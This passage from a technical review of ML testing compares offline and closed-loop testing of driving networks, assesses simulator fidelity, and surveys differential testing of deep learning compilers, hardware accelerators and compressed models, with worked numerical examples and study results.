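An average of error sizes also ignores their direction. Suppose a network steers 3 degrees too far right in one frame and 3 degrees too far left in the next, alternating at 20 frames per second. Its average error is 3 degrees, so it fails the offline test, but the errors nearly cancel and the car drifts only about 10 centimetres in three seconds.

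### Comparing the two kinds of test

Ul Haq and colleagues measured how often this happens with Autumn and Chauffeur, two of the Udacity steering networks. They needed a simulator for the closed-loop tests, so they first checked whether the networks treat simulated images like real ones. They generated 100 random sunny scenes in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator, and for 92 of them found a stretch of Udacity's recording with similar steering angles. They then compared each network's mean absolute error on the two versions,

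$$MAE = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|\theta_i-\hat\theta_i|$$

where θ_i is the correct angle for frame i and θ̂_i is the network's. The errors on real and simulated images differed by 0.7 degrees on average for Autumn and by 2 degrees for Chauffeur. The researchers concluded that simulated images are a reliable substitute. That seems generous in Chauffeur's case, because the gap exceeded 2.5 degrees in almost a third of the pairs, always because Chauffeur did worse on the simulated images.

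For the main comparison they generated 50 new scenarios, now including rain, snow and fog, and tested each network on them offline and in the closed loop. Offline, they computed the mean absolute error of the network's steering angles on simulated images labelled with the correct angles. In the closed loop, the network steered, and they recorded the car's largest distance from the lane centre, with a limit of about 1 metre. The results disagreed in 44% of the scenarios for Autumn and 34% for Chauffeur, and in every disagreement the network passed offline and failed in the closed loop. In one scenario the network's error was below 1 degree in every frame, yet the car strayed more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre.

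Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, repeated the comparison with 90 scenarios and a third network, Komanda. The table shows how many scenarios had each result.

| Network | Passed both | Failed only in closed loop | Failed only offline | Failed both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn | 13 | 40 | 1 | 36 |
| Chauffeur | 18 | 57 | 0 | 15 |
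| Komanda | 13 | 53 | 1 | 23 |

The networks failed 224 of the 270 closed-loop drives, and offline testing flagged only 74 of those failures, about a third. In the two scenarios that failed only offline, the results were very close to both limits, and the road was too short for the car to drift any further.

Offline failures were confirmed in the closed loop in 74 of 76 cases. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the networks failed 83% of all drives, so a tester who flagged drives at random would have been right about 83% of the time.

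The counts also depend on the 2.5-degree limit. The researchers chose it by assuming that a car at 30 km/h travels for 2.7 seconds before the driver reacts. In that time the car covers 22.5 metres, and if it points 2.5 degrees away from the lane's direction, it ends up about 1 metre to the side. But a steering error makes the car turn continuously, so it drifts sideways faster, and the limit is probably too lenient. Ul Haq and colleagues report that halving the limit changes the counts, but that offline testing still gives more optimistic results than online testing.

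### Can offline results save simulator time?

A closed-loop run can take 20 to 30 minutes to compute, so testers would like to skip the runs whose result an offline test already predicts. To find such cases, Ul Haq and colleagues (2021) described each scenario by 32 attributes, such as the weather and the shape of the road, and used machine learning to derive if-then rules for when offline and closed-loop tests agree. This took more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation.

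The best rule for predicting agreement was 71% accurate and applied only to Chauffeur on certain straight roads. The most accurate rule overall, at 95%, predicted disagreement for Autumn on curved roads. The rules also differed between networks. A tester who relied on them to skip closed-loop runs would therefore miss many failures.

A network that only warns the driver does not move the car, so its errors cannot accumulate. The researchers consider offline testing sufficient for such a network, without closed-loop testing.

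### Errors that the loop absorbs

A closed loop can also make an error harmless. Suppose the network that steers 1 degree too far right also steers back by 2 degrees for every metre the car is off centre, and straightens the car as it returns. The two effects cancel when the car is half a metre to the right, so the car stays there, inside its lane.

Larger driving systems have more chances to compensate for errors because several modules work in sequence. In Baidu's Apollo, a perception module detects obstacles, a prediction module estimates where they will go, a planning module chooses a path, and a control module steers and brakes. The stray-point test of Apollo's LiDAR software covered only the perception module.

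Pham, Yang and Yang (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of LiDAR-based 3D Obstacles Detection*, traced small perception errors into the prediction stage. They moved LiDAR points by up to 2 centimetres, which is within the sensor's normal inaccuracy, and measured how far Apollo's detector then misplaced obstacles. They then fed errors of those sizes into Trajectron++, a research prediction model, and into Apollo's own prediction module, which ran in a simulator with another car in the next lane.

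With Trajectron++, typical position errors moved the predicted path by less than 16 centimetres. In most of the worst 1% of cases, it moved by less than 30 centimetres, too little to put a car in another lane. Apollo's module was much less steady. Shifting the other car by 6 centimetres in one direction and 2 in the other in every frame changed its predicted positions along the road by 11 metres on average, but shifts of 34 and 58 centimetres changed them by only about 1.2 metres. A larger error should not have a smaller effect, so some of this is probably variation between simulator runs, although the researchers repeated each case 20 times.

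They also watched the planning module in the cases with the largest changes. These changes did not necessarily cause harm, because Apollo revises its predictions and plan so often that it can correct a bad decision in a later frame.

Sometimes the correction comes too late. *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) tested a later version of Apollo with its own tool, SimsV, which adds, removes and moves pedestrians, animals and vehicles in a simulated street, then compares what Apollo detects with what is there. In half of 300 five-second drives using both camera and LiDAR, Apollo missed at least 40% of the obstacles on average. It detected a typical car in 80% of frames and a typical pedestrian in only 30%.

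The researchers then picked the most worrying of 1,200 drives and let them run for up to 45 seconds. About a dozen ended badly, eight of them in collisions. These counts don't give a crash rate, because most of the 1,200 drives ran for only five seconds. Even among the drives chosen for being dangerous, missed obstacles were far more common than bad outcomes, so most of the misses probably had no effect on the car.

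In one collision, Apollo planned a path that accounted for a pedestrian, failed to detect the person for a few frames, and replanned as if the road were clear. It detected the pedestrian in 45% of frames during the four seconds before the collision, but reliably only in the last half-second. A frame-by-frame score would be the same if as many misses had occurred at harmless moments.

### How far can a simulator be trusted?

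Closed-loop results depend on the simulator as well as the driving system. Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020), in *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, ran the same tests in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. The tested system, PeVi, warns a driver about pedestrians. The scene was deliberately simple, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing it.

A search program varied the car's speed and the pedestrian's position, speed and direction to bring the two as close together as possible. It produced 400 dangerous scenarios in each simulator. A scenario counted as unsafe if PeVi failed to detect the pedestrian and the car hit or nearly hit them. The totals were similar, with 229 unsafe scenarios in PreScan and 236 in Pro-SiVIC.

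Individual scenarios often had different outcomes in the two simulators. Of the 229 unsafe PreScan scenarios, only 78 were also unsafe in Pro-SiVIC. In 45 others PeVi detected the pedestrian, and in the remaining 106 the car and pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. Of the 236 unsafe Pro-SiVIC scenarios, 212 were also unsafe in PreScan. In PreScan, 396 of the 400 scenarios ended in a collision, so at least 102 of those 106 had been collisions there. This suggests that the simulators move cars and pedestrians differently, which is unrelated to PeVi's ability to detect pedestrians.

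Engineers who wanted to repair PeVi would have reached different conclusions from the two simulators. In PreScan, most of the unsafe scenarios involved a car going faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC the pedestrian's direction was the main factor. The only finding the simulators shared was that PeVi failed in every scenario at 72 km/h or more.

Running one scenario in two simulators is a kind of differential test, but when the results differ, the test does not show which simulator is closer to reality. Borg and colleagues recommend testing in several simulators. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combines two simulators to test lane-keeping networks, giving priority to failures that occur in both. The combination predicted a network's failures on a digital twin better than either simulator did alone. Because the digital twin was also virtual, this result does not show how well the method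 predicts failures on a road. Testers who use the method may also set aside a real failure that only one simulator can reproduce.

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared three lane-keeping networks on a physical 1:16 scale electric car and in a simulator that models the same car. The physical car drove on an indoor-sized test track without traffic. It could not measure its distance from the lane centre, so they trained another network to estimate it from camera images. They trained that network on simulator images that a generative network had made look real.

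The steering angles of the real and virtual cars were statistically indistinguishable, but the cars' positions in the lane sometimes differed. Some of that difference may come from how the positions were estimated. The difference still fits the results of Ul Haq and colleagues, because similar steering errors can produce different drives.

Over 642 runs, Stocco and colleagues also altered the camera images to cause failures. Corrupted images caused more frequent and more severe failures on the physical car than in the simulator, but adversarial attacks were more effective in the simulator. A tester therefore can't correct for the simulator by assuming that it always overestimates or always underestimates the danger.

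The simulator still helped to save money by halving the number of tests on the physical car. The researchers measured how uncertain each network was by running it repeatedly on the same image with some neurons randomly switched off and checking how much its answers varied. They used this uncertainty in simulation to choose which tests to repeat on the physical car.

### Metamorphic relations for a whole drive

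A simulator provides a partial oracle because it can detect a collision or a lane departure, but it can't determine whether a car that got through fog without hitting anything drove sensibly. A metamorphic relation can help by comparing two complete drives. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses such relations, including one that a car should slow down when visibility falls.

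Their tool, CoCoMagic, starts with a source scenario, such as a route with other traffic in clear weather. It changes the scenario, runs both versions in a simulator, and compares what the car did over time. If the relation requires the speed to stay the same, the size of the violation can be

$$D(T_s,T_q)=\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(t_s,t_q)\in M}\left(|t_s-t_q|-\phi\right)$$

where T_s and T_q are the series of speeds in the source and follow-up drives, M is the set of matched pairs of moments, and φ is the tolerance. The matching can allow for a car that reaches the same point slightly later. Suppose the speeds are 30, 30 and 30 km/h in the source drive and 30, 27 and 24 in the follow-up, with a tolerance of 2. The three terms are −2, 1 and 4, which average 1. A positive result is a violation.

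Averaging over the drive can hide a short lapse. If a car's speed differs by 10 km/h for one second of a 60-second drive and matches for the rest, the average is about −1.8, so the drive passes. Averaging could also hide a brief lapse like Apollo's with the pedestrian. The method lets the tester choose another measure, such as the largest difference at any moment, which would catch the one-second difference in speed.

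CoCoMagic also uses differential testing, to find out what an update has changed. It runs each pair of scenarios on the old and the new version of a driving system and computes

$$\mathit{Diff} = |\max(E_{new},0)-\max(E_{old},0)|$$

where E is the size of each version's violation. If the old version satisfies the relation and the new one breaks it by 1, the difference is 1. The absolute value means that a repaired fault scores as highly as a new one, so the tester has to look at the two violations to see which it is. A fault that both versions share to the same degree scores zero.

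The search keeps one collection of scenarios and another of changes, such as adding a pedestrian or altering the weather. It scores each scenario by the largest difference it has produced when paired with a change, and scores each change the same way. It then recombines and varies the highest-scoring scenarios and changes. To keep the tests realistic, it favours cases close to situations recorded while the driving system was running.

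Yousefizadeh and colleagues tested CoCoMagic on Interfuser, a driving system built around a neural network, in the simulator Carla. CoCoMagic found more distinct, severe differences between versions than the simpler searches they compared it with. A second program summarises the results as rules about the conditions in which the versions behave differently, which gives developers a starting point for finding the cause.

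## How are bugs found in deep learning libraries and compilers?

When a simulated car leaves its lane, the cause may be the network's weights or a bug in the framework. To find framework bugs, testers run the same network in two ways that should give the same results, and investigate when the results differ. They have found hundreds of bugs this way, and developers have confirmed most of those reported. Testing tools still miss many bugs that users run into, largely because the test programs they generate lack much of what real programs contain.

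### The layers between a model and a chip

A developer writes a network in Python as a series of operations on tensors, which are arrays of numbers. By default, PyTorch runs each operation as soon as Python reaches it, which is called eager mode. PyTorch has a separate routine for each type of chip, so it runs different code for the same addition on a computer's main processor (the CPU) and on a graphics card (the GPU).

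Eager mode runs operations one at a time, whereas a compiler can merge several into one faster step. *Demystifying Deep Learning Compiler Frontend Bugs* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile, does this. Its first part, TorchDynamo, steps through the Python program and records the operations as a graph. It also creates guards, the conditions under which the graph stays valid, such as the input having a certain shape. AOTAutograd then adds the gradient calculations that training needs. TorchInductor merges and rearranges the operations and writes low-level code, which another compiler turns into machine instructions. PyTorch stores the result and reuses it on later calls as long as the guards hold.

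Testers can make four comparisons across these layers:

- They can run one model in two libraries. CRADLE (2019) was the first tool to do this with publicly available models, and it found seven inconsistencies and five crashes in TensorFlow, CNTK and Theano.
- They can run one library on two chips, usually a CPU and a GPU.
- They can run one program in eager mode and again after compiling it.
- They can make two different calls that should be equivalent. PyTorch has a function that adds one tensor to the quotient of two others, for example, and if the divisor is all ones, the result should match plain addition. The tool DeepREL searches a library for functions that behave alike, and EAGLE builds pairs of graphs that use different operations to compute the same thing.

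In all four, the two routes can agree on a wrong answer if they share the faulty code.

Comparing two libraries is also difficult because they don't always define an operation in the same way. *Testing Deep Learning Libraries via Neurosymbolic Constraint Learning* (Naziri, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which PyTorch and TensorFlow ran local response normalization on the same three numbers with the same settings. For the first number, PyTorch returned 2.74 and TensorFlow returned 9.86. Both are correct, because PyTorch divides one of the settings by another before using it (10 ÷ 5 = 2) and TensorFlow does not. The actual bug in the example is in TensorFlow, which accepted a setting of −1 on the CPU but stopped with an error on the GPU.

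### How testers make the programs

CRADLE used existing models unchanged, while its successors LEMON, AUDEE and COMET alter such models to get more tests out of them. According to *Deep Learning Framework Testing via Model Mutation* (Mu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the tools copy, delete or swap layers, change a layer's settings or input shape, or disturb its weights. Depending on the type of change, between 15.9% and 36.3% of the altered models were useless as tests because they crashed or produced numbers outside the usable range for reasons unrelated to framework bugs.

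Other tools test one library function at a time, so they need to know which inputs the function accepts. For example, PyTorch can add a tensor of shape 5 × 3 × 4 × 1 to one of shape 3 × 1 × 1, but not a 3 × 4 tensor to a 2 × 4 one. The documentation often scatters these rules over several pages or omits them. FreeFuzz collects valid inputs from open-source code, and DocTer extracts rules from the documentation.

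Centaur, a tool by Naziri and colleagues, learns rules for a function's valid inputs. A language model proposes candidate rules in a fixed formal grammar, and Centaur keeps those that every known valid input satisfies. It then tries removing each rule in turn and discards it only if the share of valid inputs doesn't drop. Finally, a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of formulas, generates new inputs from the remaining rules.

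About 98% of Centaur's inputs for PyTorch were valid, compared with 43% for TitanFuzz, which asks a language model to write the test programs directly. Despite this, Centaur reached only about 200 more branches per function than TitanFuzz, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Language models may write better tests when testers tell them what to look for. Yuan and colleagues studied 123 past bugs in TorchDynamo. Of these, 28 gave inconsistent results and the rest caused crashes or timeouts. In one, the compiled program ignored a programmer's definition of equality when it checked whether two objects were unequal. They sorted the bugs into 17 kinds by cause and had a language model write ten new tests for each kind. Of these 170 tests, 23 exposed new bugs, and developers have confirmed 15 of the bugs. Some of the new bugs had the same cause as bugs that developers had already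 patched, because the patches covered only the cases in the original reports.

### How different is too different?

Two correct ways of computing the same result seldom return identical numbers. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so a computer rounds after almost every step, and the order of the steps affects the result. Near 100,000, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.003 to 100,000 gives 100,000, and then subtracting 100,000 leaves 0. If a compiler reorders the steps so that the subtraction comes first, the result is 0.003.

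Testers allow for this with a tolerance. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap: Revealing Inconsistencies Across Heterogeneous AI Accelerators*, take their formula from the test suites of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Two outputs a and b count as equal if

$$|a-b| \le 0.0005 + 0.0001\,|b|$$

In the example above, the outputs 0 and 0.003 differ by six times the limit, so the test reports a bug even though both routes rounded correctly. Conversely, if a function should return 0.0003 but a faulty version returns 0, the difference is within the limit and the test passes. If the next step then takes a logarithm, the program gets minus infinity instead of about −8. Lowering the limit to 0.0001 would catch this bug but also flag more harmless rounding.

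A large model has a further difficulty, since small differences can grow from layer to layer. Testers therefore also look for the layer where the difference jumps. Mu and colleagues write D_i for the average absolute difference between two frameworks' outputs at layer i, and compute

$$R_i=\left|\frac{D_i-D_{i-1}}{D_{i-1}+10^{-7}}\right|$$

The test reports a bug when R exceeds a fixed limit of 1,000. If two frameworks agree exactly up to some layer and then differ by 0.0002, R is 2,000 and the test reports a bug, even if the difference is only rounding error. If they already differ by 0.0001 and a faulty layer raises this to 0.05, R is about 500 and the test misses the bug, although the difference is 250 times as large as in the first case.

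*Stateful Testing for Deep Learning Compilers* (Ge, Qian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single limit with several checks. Its tool, Rondo, sets different tolerances for different number formats and checks that the two outputs have the same structure and number format, with zeros in the same places. On a set of 50,074 labelled tests, comparing only the numbers from three ways of running each program detected 382 real failures. The extra checks raised this to 487, with three false alarms in both cases. The zero check would catch the missing 0.0003, but it would also flag the harmless difference between 0 and 0.003.

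Developers and testers can disagree about whether a difference in outputs is a bug. Centaur found an input for which PyTorch's CPU and GPU outputs differed by 1.0737 × 10⁹. PyTorch's developers rejected the report, explaining that the CPU and GPU use different numerical libraries, LAPACK and cuSOLVER, and that numerical differences between them are normal. Naziri and colleagues still consider it a real bug.

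Whether a gap of a billion is defensible depends on the size of the outputs. The gap, 1.0737 × 10⁹, is 2³⁰, which is the distance between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers from about 9 × 10¹⁵ to 1.8 × 10¹⁶. If the outputs were in that range, the two chips differed by the smallest possible step. If the outputs were small, at least one was badly wrong, unless the problem magnifies tiny rounding differences, as some systems of equations do. The paper gives only the difference, so readers can't tell who was right.

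### Comparing chips from different makers

Most framework tests use NVIDIA's graphics cards, but cloud companies also offer cheaper chips that are supposed to run the same programs. Wen and colleagues compared NVIDIA's H200, AMD's MI300X, Intel's Max 1100, Huawei's Ascend 910B and Apple's M4 Pro. They took about 4,000 real models apart and joined random pieces into 100,000 new ones, then ran each new model on every chip with the same random inputs. They traced any difference in the outputs back to the first operation where the chips' results diverged.

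The outputs matched NVIDIA's on 99.8% of models for AMD's chip, 99.6% for Intel's, 95% for Huawei's and 86% for Apple's. Causes of the mismatches included faulty operations, different treatment of exceptional values such as infinity, and operations whose result the specification leaves undefined. So, as with C compilers, a mismatch does not necessarily mean that either chip's software is at fault.

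On the Apple and Huawei chips, compiling also caused problems: about 2% of models failed to compile, and about 1.1% gave different results once compiled. The researchers traced the discrepancies to seven flaws in PyTorch and to platform-specific problems: 13 for Huawei, 11 for Apple, four for AMD, three for Intel and one for NVIDIA. These platform-specific counts add up to 32, although the paper's abstract gives 40. Random inputs and randomly joined models probably trigger unusual cases more often than ordinary use does, so a user moving a well-known model to another chip may see fewer differences.

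### What five tools missed in PyTorch's compiler

*Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li et al., 2026) studies bugs that make torch.compile return wrong results without crashing, which makes them harder to notice. PyTorch's developers marked 296 reports as high priority between April 2024 and April 2025, and 57 of them (about 19%) concerned wrong outputs from compiled models.

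One such bug prevented OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, from converging in training, meaning that its error did not settle at a low level. No error message pointed to the compiler, so a developer would naturally suspect the data or the training settings first, the habit that Dwarakanath and colleagues complained of.

Li and colleagues searched two years of PyTorch reports to see what correctness bugs in torch.compile have in common. From the 2,542 reports that mentioned torch.compile, they kept 116 distinct bugs that developers had confirmed and explained, and sorted them by where the compiler goes wrong.

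Graph-related bugs arise when the compiler records the program incorrectly. In one example, a program used a PyTorch feature to replace every addition with a multiplication, so x + x should have returned 9 for an input of 3. The compiled version ignored the replacement and returned 6. In another, a model moved one place along a list on each call and should have returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5 because it reused old code after the position had changed.

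Operator-related bugs arise when the compiler translates an operation into simpler ones or into low-level code. The compiler may omit a special case or choose a formula that loses accuracy for extreme values.

Memory-related bugs mostly involve operations that overwrite a tensor in place to save memory. Two variables in a program can refer to the same stored numbers. If the compiler doesn't account for this, the compiled program may change numbers that should have stayed the same, or fail to change numbers that should have been updated.

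Li and colleagues then ran five existing tools on the PyTorch versions that contained the bugs. NNSmith and NeuRI build networks from rules about which operations fit together, Opera reuses a library's own tests, and WhiteFox and DeepConstr use language models. They counted a bug as found if one of a tool's tests failed before the developers' fix and passed after it. They could check this for 77 of the 116 bugs, since the others lacked, for example, an identifiable fix or code to reproduce them.

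| Type of bug | All bugs studied | Bugs used to test the tools | Found by at least one tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator-related | 44 | 33 | 17 |
| Memory-related | 39 | 22 | 6 |
| Graph-related | 23 | 15 | 0 |
| Other | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Total | 116 | 77 | 26 |

Together the five tools found 26 of the 77 bugs, or 33.8%. NeuRI and WhiteFox found 12 each, DeepConstr six, and Opera and NNSmith four each. The bugs had all reached users, so the figure estimates how much trouble the tools would have prevented. It excludes any other bugs the tools may have found.

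The tools missed the 15 graph-related bugs for two reasons. Four needed a different kind of check, such as calling the compiled model several times, whereas the tools run it once and compare the results. The other 11 needed programs that the tools rarely generate. The tools generate networks full of mathematical operations, but these bugs mostly depend on the ordinary code around them, such as Python loops or a setting that changes how PyTorch behaves.

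For the other types of bug, the tools usually used the right operations, but not under the conditions that trigger the bugs. Of the 16 operator-related bugs that they missed, 13 involved a single operation that at least one tool had tested, but appeared only with particular inputs, such as extreme values or a setting at the edge of its range. The tools also covered nearly all the in-place operations behind the missed memory bugs, but did not apply them to tensors that shared memory in complicated ways. Counting the operations that a tool has tried therefore overstates how thoroughly it has tested them, much as neuron coverage overstates how thoroughly a network has been tested.

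### Learning from old bugs

Li and colleagues used their findings to build a tool, AlignGuard. For each past bug, a language model reads the report, the fix and the researchers' classification, and describes what triggered the bug. It then turns the description into rules, each with a condition and an action. One rule might be to overwrite part of a tensor if it shares memory with another tensor. A smaller language model applies the rules to 341 tests from PyTorch's own test suite, and AlignGuard checks whether the compiled and uncompiled results agree.

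AlignGuard found 23 new bugs, and PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them. They marked 14 as high priority and had fixed 10 by the time of the paper. Of the 23 bugs, 12 were related to memory, 7 to operators, 3 to graphs and 1 to precision.

One of the memory bugs occurs in a simple program that doubles a tensor x, joins x to a second tensor, swaps the first two columns of the result, and adds x to those columns. If the first row of x starts as 0 and 1, doubling makes it 0 and 2, swapping the joined copy gives 2 and 0, and the correct sum is 2 and 2. The compiled program returned 4 and 0, which is the result if the swap also changes x itself.

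AlignGuard has more information to guide it than the five earlier tools, because it starts from the causes of known bugs. It is therefore likely to find similar bugs and less likely to find entirely new kinds. Three graph-related bugs out of 23 is a modest result for the type that the other tools missed completely. All three had a similar cause, with the compiled program drawing different random numbers than the uncompiled one.

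### Bugs that depend on an earlier call

A compiler that stores compiled code for reuse can return a wrong result because of an earlier call. Ge and colleagues call this a stateful bug. In one PyTorch case, a program called a function that added its inputs, 6 and 3, and correctly got 9. It then called a second function, which had the same code structure but multiplied the inputs. The answer should have been 18, but PyTorch reused the code compiled for the addition and returned 9. A test that made only one of the two calls would have passed.

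The uncompiled result alone can't show whether the earlier call caused the error, so Rondo runs each series of calls in three ways: without compiling, compiling afresh for every call, and reusing stored compiled code across calls. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a weight of 2, and the program then changes the weight to 4. For an input of 3, the correct answer changes from 6 to 12. If the model returns 12 when freshly compiled but 6 with the stored code, the stored code is the cause.

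Rondo builds the series by changing inputs, updating weights, switching between training and inference, or repeating an earlier call, and it favours series that trigger compiler behaviour it has rarely recorded. Ge and colleagues ran it on PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and MindSpore with 24 common network designs. It found 117 bugs, 35 of them stateful. For example, TensorFlow reused the same compiled code for +0.0 and −0.0 even though the program treated them differently, so the result depended on which value came first.

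Rondo also checks properties that must hold whichever way the program runs, such as mathematical limits on a result. These checks can catch faults that all three ways of running share. In the labelled set, they detected 52 more failing tests and raised one more false alarm. Even so, 600 of Rondo's tests ran only about 15% of the lines of Python code in PyTorch's compiler, compared with 14% for the best of the other tools compared.

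### How many of the reports were real?

Developers decide whether a report describes a bug, so testers usually quote the number of reports that developers confirmed. The table includes ModelMeta, a tool by Mu et al. that applies metamorphic relations to whole models. It inserts structures that should leave a model's output unchanged, then compares outputs, training error, memory use and running time.

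| Tool or approach | Source | Bugs reported | Confirmed | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model mutation | Mu and colleagues | 39 | 31 | 8 |
| ModelMeta | Mu et al. | 31 | 27 | 11 |
| Centaur | Naziri and colleagues | 26 | 18 | 1 |
| Tests based on past causes | Yuan and colleagues | 23 | 15 | 10 |
| AlignGuard | Li and colleagues | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| Rondo | Ge and colleagues | 39 | 35 | 18 |

Developers confirmed between 65% and 100% of the reported bugs, depending on the study. They had rejected four of Centaur's 26 reports and not yet decided on four others. All eight of Yuan and colleagues' unconfirmed reports were still pending.

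These rates are a poor guide to how often a tool's alarms are right, because researchers discard false alarms and duplicates before reporting bugs. When Mu and colleagues ran COMET on current frameworks, it produced 320 crash reports. They inspected these by hand and were left with six different crashes, three of which developers confirmed. LEMON's two crash reports were both false alarms. CRADLE, LEMON and COMET found no inconsistent outputs in this experiment, and CRADLE found nothing at all, perhaps because the frameworks now run its unaltered public models correctly.

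Mu and colleagues also point out that developers often ignore reports from such tools because the failing models look nothing like real ones. They classified 3,000 reports that developers had marked as important and found that about 26% concerned crashes and 10% wrong or inconsistent outputs. Others concerned memory, speed and installation problems, which can't be found by comparing outputs. ModelMeta found seven such bugs, five in resource use and two in speed.

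### A compiler fault in a deployed model

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes faults that had degraded the answers of its model Claude. One was in XLA, the compiler that prepares models for Google's TPU chips. A language model scores every possible next word (or piece of a word), and the software picks from the highest-scoring ones. Anthropic used a fast, approximate operation to find these, and for some batch sizes and model configurations the compiled operation returned completely wrong results.

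The compiler fault had been hidden by a workaround for a different problem, in which calculations at two levels of precision disagreed about the most probable word. When Anthropic replaced the workaround in August 2025, the fault began to affect answers. It was hard to reproduce because whether it appeared depended on which operations ran before and after it, and even on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on.

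Before release, Anthropic relied mainly on benchmarks, safety evaluations and trials with small groups of users. These missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so occasional wrong words barely changed the test scores. A differential test could have run the approximate and exact operations on the same word scores and counted a single missing top word as a failure. But it would have had to use the live system's batch sizes and surrounding operations, because the approximate operation could work correctly on its own. Anthropic switched to the exact operation despite a small loss of speed, and said it would run quality checks continuously on its live systems.

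## Does a model behave the same after it is compressed or converted?

Before putting a trained network to use, developers often compress it so that it fits on a phone or costs less to run, or convert it from one framework's format to another's. The copy is supposed to do the same job as the original, so a tester can run both on the same input and compare the answers. On ordinary inputs, a carefully compressed copy almost always agrees with its original. But a search can find inputs on which nearly any copy and its original disagree, some converters damage the model without warning, and companies that host language models do not always serve the model their customers expect.

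### What changes in the copy

Quantization stores a network's weights with fewer bits. Frameworks usually keep each weight as a 32-bit number, and 8-bit quantization rounds it to one of about 256 levels. If a layer's weights lie between −1 and 1 and the quantized copy stores them as whole numbers from −127 to 127, a weight of 0.3141 becomes 40, which stands for 40/127, or 0.3150. The error is tiny, but a network multiplies thousands of weights by their inputs and adds the results, and the errors need not cancel. Quantization to 8 bits shrinks a model with 8 billion weights from 32 gigabytes to 8.

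Pruning removes weights that seem to contribute little, usually by setting every weight whose magnitude is below some threshold to zero. It can also remove whole neurons or layers. A third method, knowledge distillation, trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one, so the result is a new network.

A converter rewrites a network for another framework, often through the shared file format ONNX, replacing each operation with an equivalent one. The converted model's outputs should match the original's, apart from the small rounding differences that framework testers tolerate.

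A compressed or converted model is meant to reproduce the original, which its developers have tested, so the original can serve as an imperfect reference. A disagreement between their outputs is evidence that compression or conversion changed the model's behavior, even on an input that nobody can label. DeepXplore has no such reference because it compares independently trained networks.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

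Developers usually check a copy by measuring its accuracy on the test data. Suppose the original is 92% accurate and the copy 91.5%, so they get 8% and 8.5% of inputs wrong. They can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. That share is largest when their errors never coincide, which gives 8 + 8.5 = 16.5%. Disagreement is smallest when the copy repeats every one of the original's errors, down to the same wrong label, and adds another 0.5%. For accuracies a and b, the rate of disagreement d therefore satisfies

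$$|a-b| \le d \le (1-a)+(1-b)$$

(The upper limit is 1 if the sum is larger.) The two networks could disagree on between 50 and 1,650 of 10,000 test images.

Mildly compressed models tend to disagree with the original on close to the smallest number of inputs that their accuracies allow, presumably because they inherit most of the original's mistakes. *Finding Deviated Behaviors of the Compressed DNN Models for Image Classifications* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports on a classifier of small colour photos that was 91.20% accurate both before and after 8-bit quantization. The two versions could have disagreed on as many as 1,760 of the 10,000 test images, but they disagreed on 62. For a small digit classifier, the count was 9 of 10,000.

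### Searching without gradients

DeepXplore uses gradients to find inputs on which two networks disagree, but a compressed copy often has no useful gradient. PyTorch does not compute gradients for integer weights, and software for running compressed models on phones usually returns only the final scores. Attacking the original model instead helps little, because the attack tends to affect both versions alike. Tian, Zhang and colleagues made adversarial images against three models that classify digits, and on average only 18.6 out of 10,000 images made the compressed copy disagree with the original.

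Testers alter inputs more or less at random and keep the promising ones. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same answer on all 10,000 test images. Their tool then added random noise to test images and kept altering any image that produced activations in the 32-bit network unlike any seen before. It found disagreements for 70% of the starting images. A purely random search with the same number of alterations found none.

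Odena and Goodfellow allow each pixel to change by at most 0.4 and argue that nearly all the resulting images keep a clear label. But 0.4 is a large change if black is 0 and white is 1, and they report no check with human judges.

*DiffChaser*, by Xie and colleagues (2019), needs only the two networks' outputs. It keeps a pool of altered versions of an image, combines pairs of them, and favors images near a decision boundary, where one network's top confidence is barely above its k-th highest. But this criterion measures one network's uncertainty and ignores how much the two networks' outputs differ.

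Tian, Zhang and colleagues' tool, DFLARE, works on one image at a time. It applies a random change, such as blur or noise, and keeps the result if it does not lower the score

$$H(x) = \frac{|p_f(x)-p_g(x)|}{0.001} + O(x)$$

Here p_f(x) and p_g(x) are the original's and the copy's confidence in their shared answer. O(x) is 1 if the two networks' outputs are unlike any pair seen earlier in the search, and 0 otherwise. If the confidences are 0.95 and 0.93, the first term is 20. O(x) adds at most 1, the same as widening the confidence gap by 0.001, so it mainly matters when images have almost equal gaps.

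DFLARE found a disagreement for all 500 starting images on each of 21 pairs of networks, after about 25 tries on average. Tian, Zhang and colleagues also ran DiffChaser, which needed about 3,600 tries on average and succeeded for 96% of starting images on digits and small photos but only 12% to 21% on ImageNet. They stopped each search after 180 seconds, and DiffChaser's average time on ImageNet was close to that limit, so it might have done better with more time.

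Without the term O(x), which rewards novelty, DFLARE's average success rate fell to 83%, and its rate on one digit classifier fell to 41%. Rewarding novelty therefore helped more here than neuron coverage did in most of the studies of test generation. Two nearly identical networks may give such similar confidences that the difference between them does little to guide a search.

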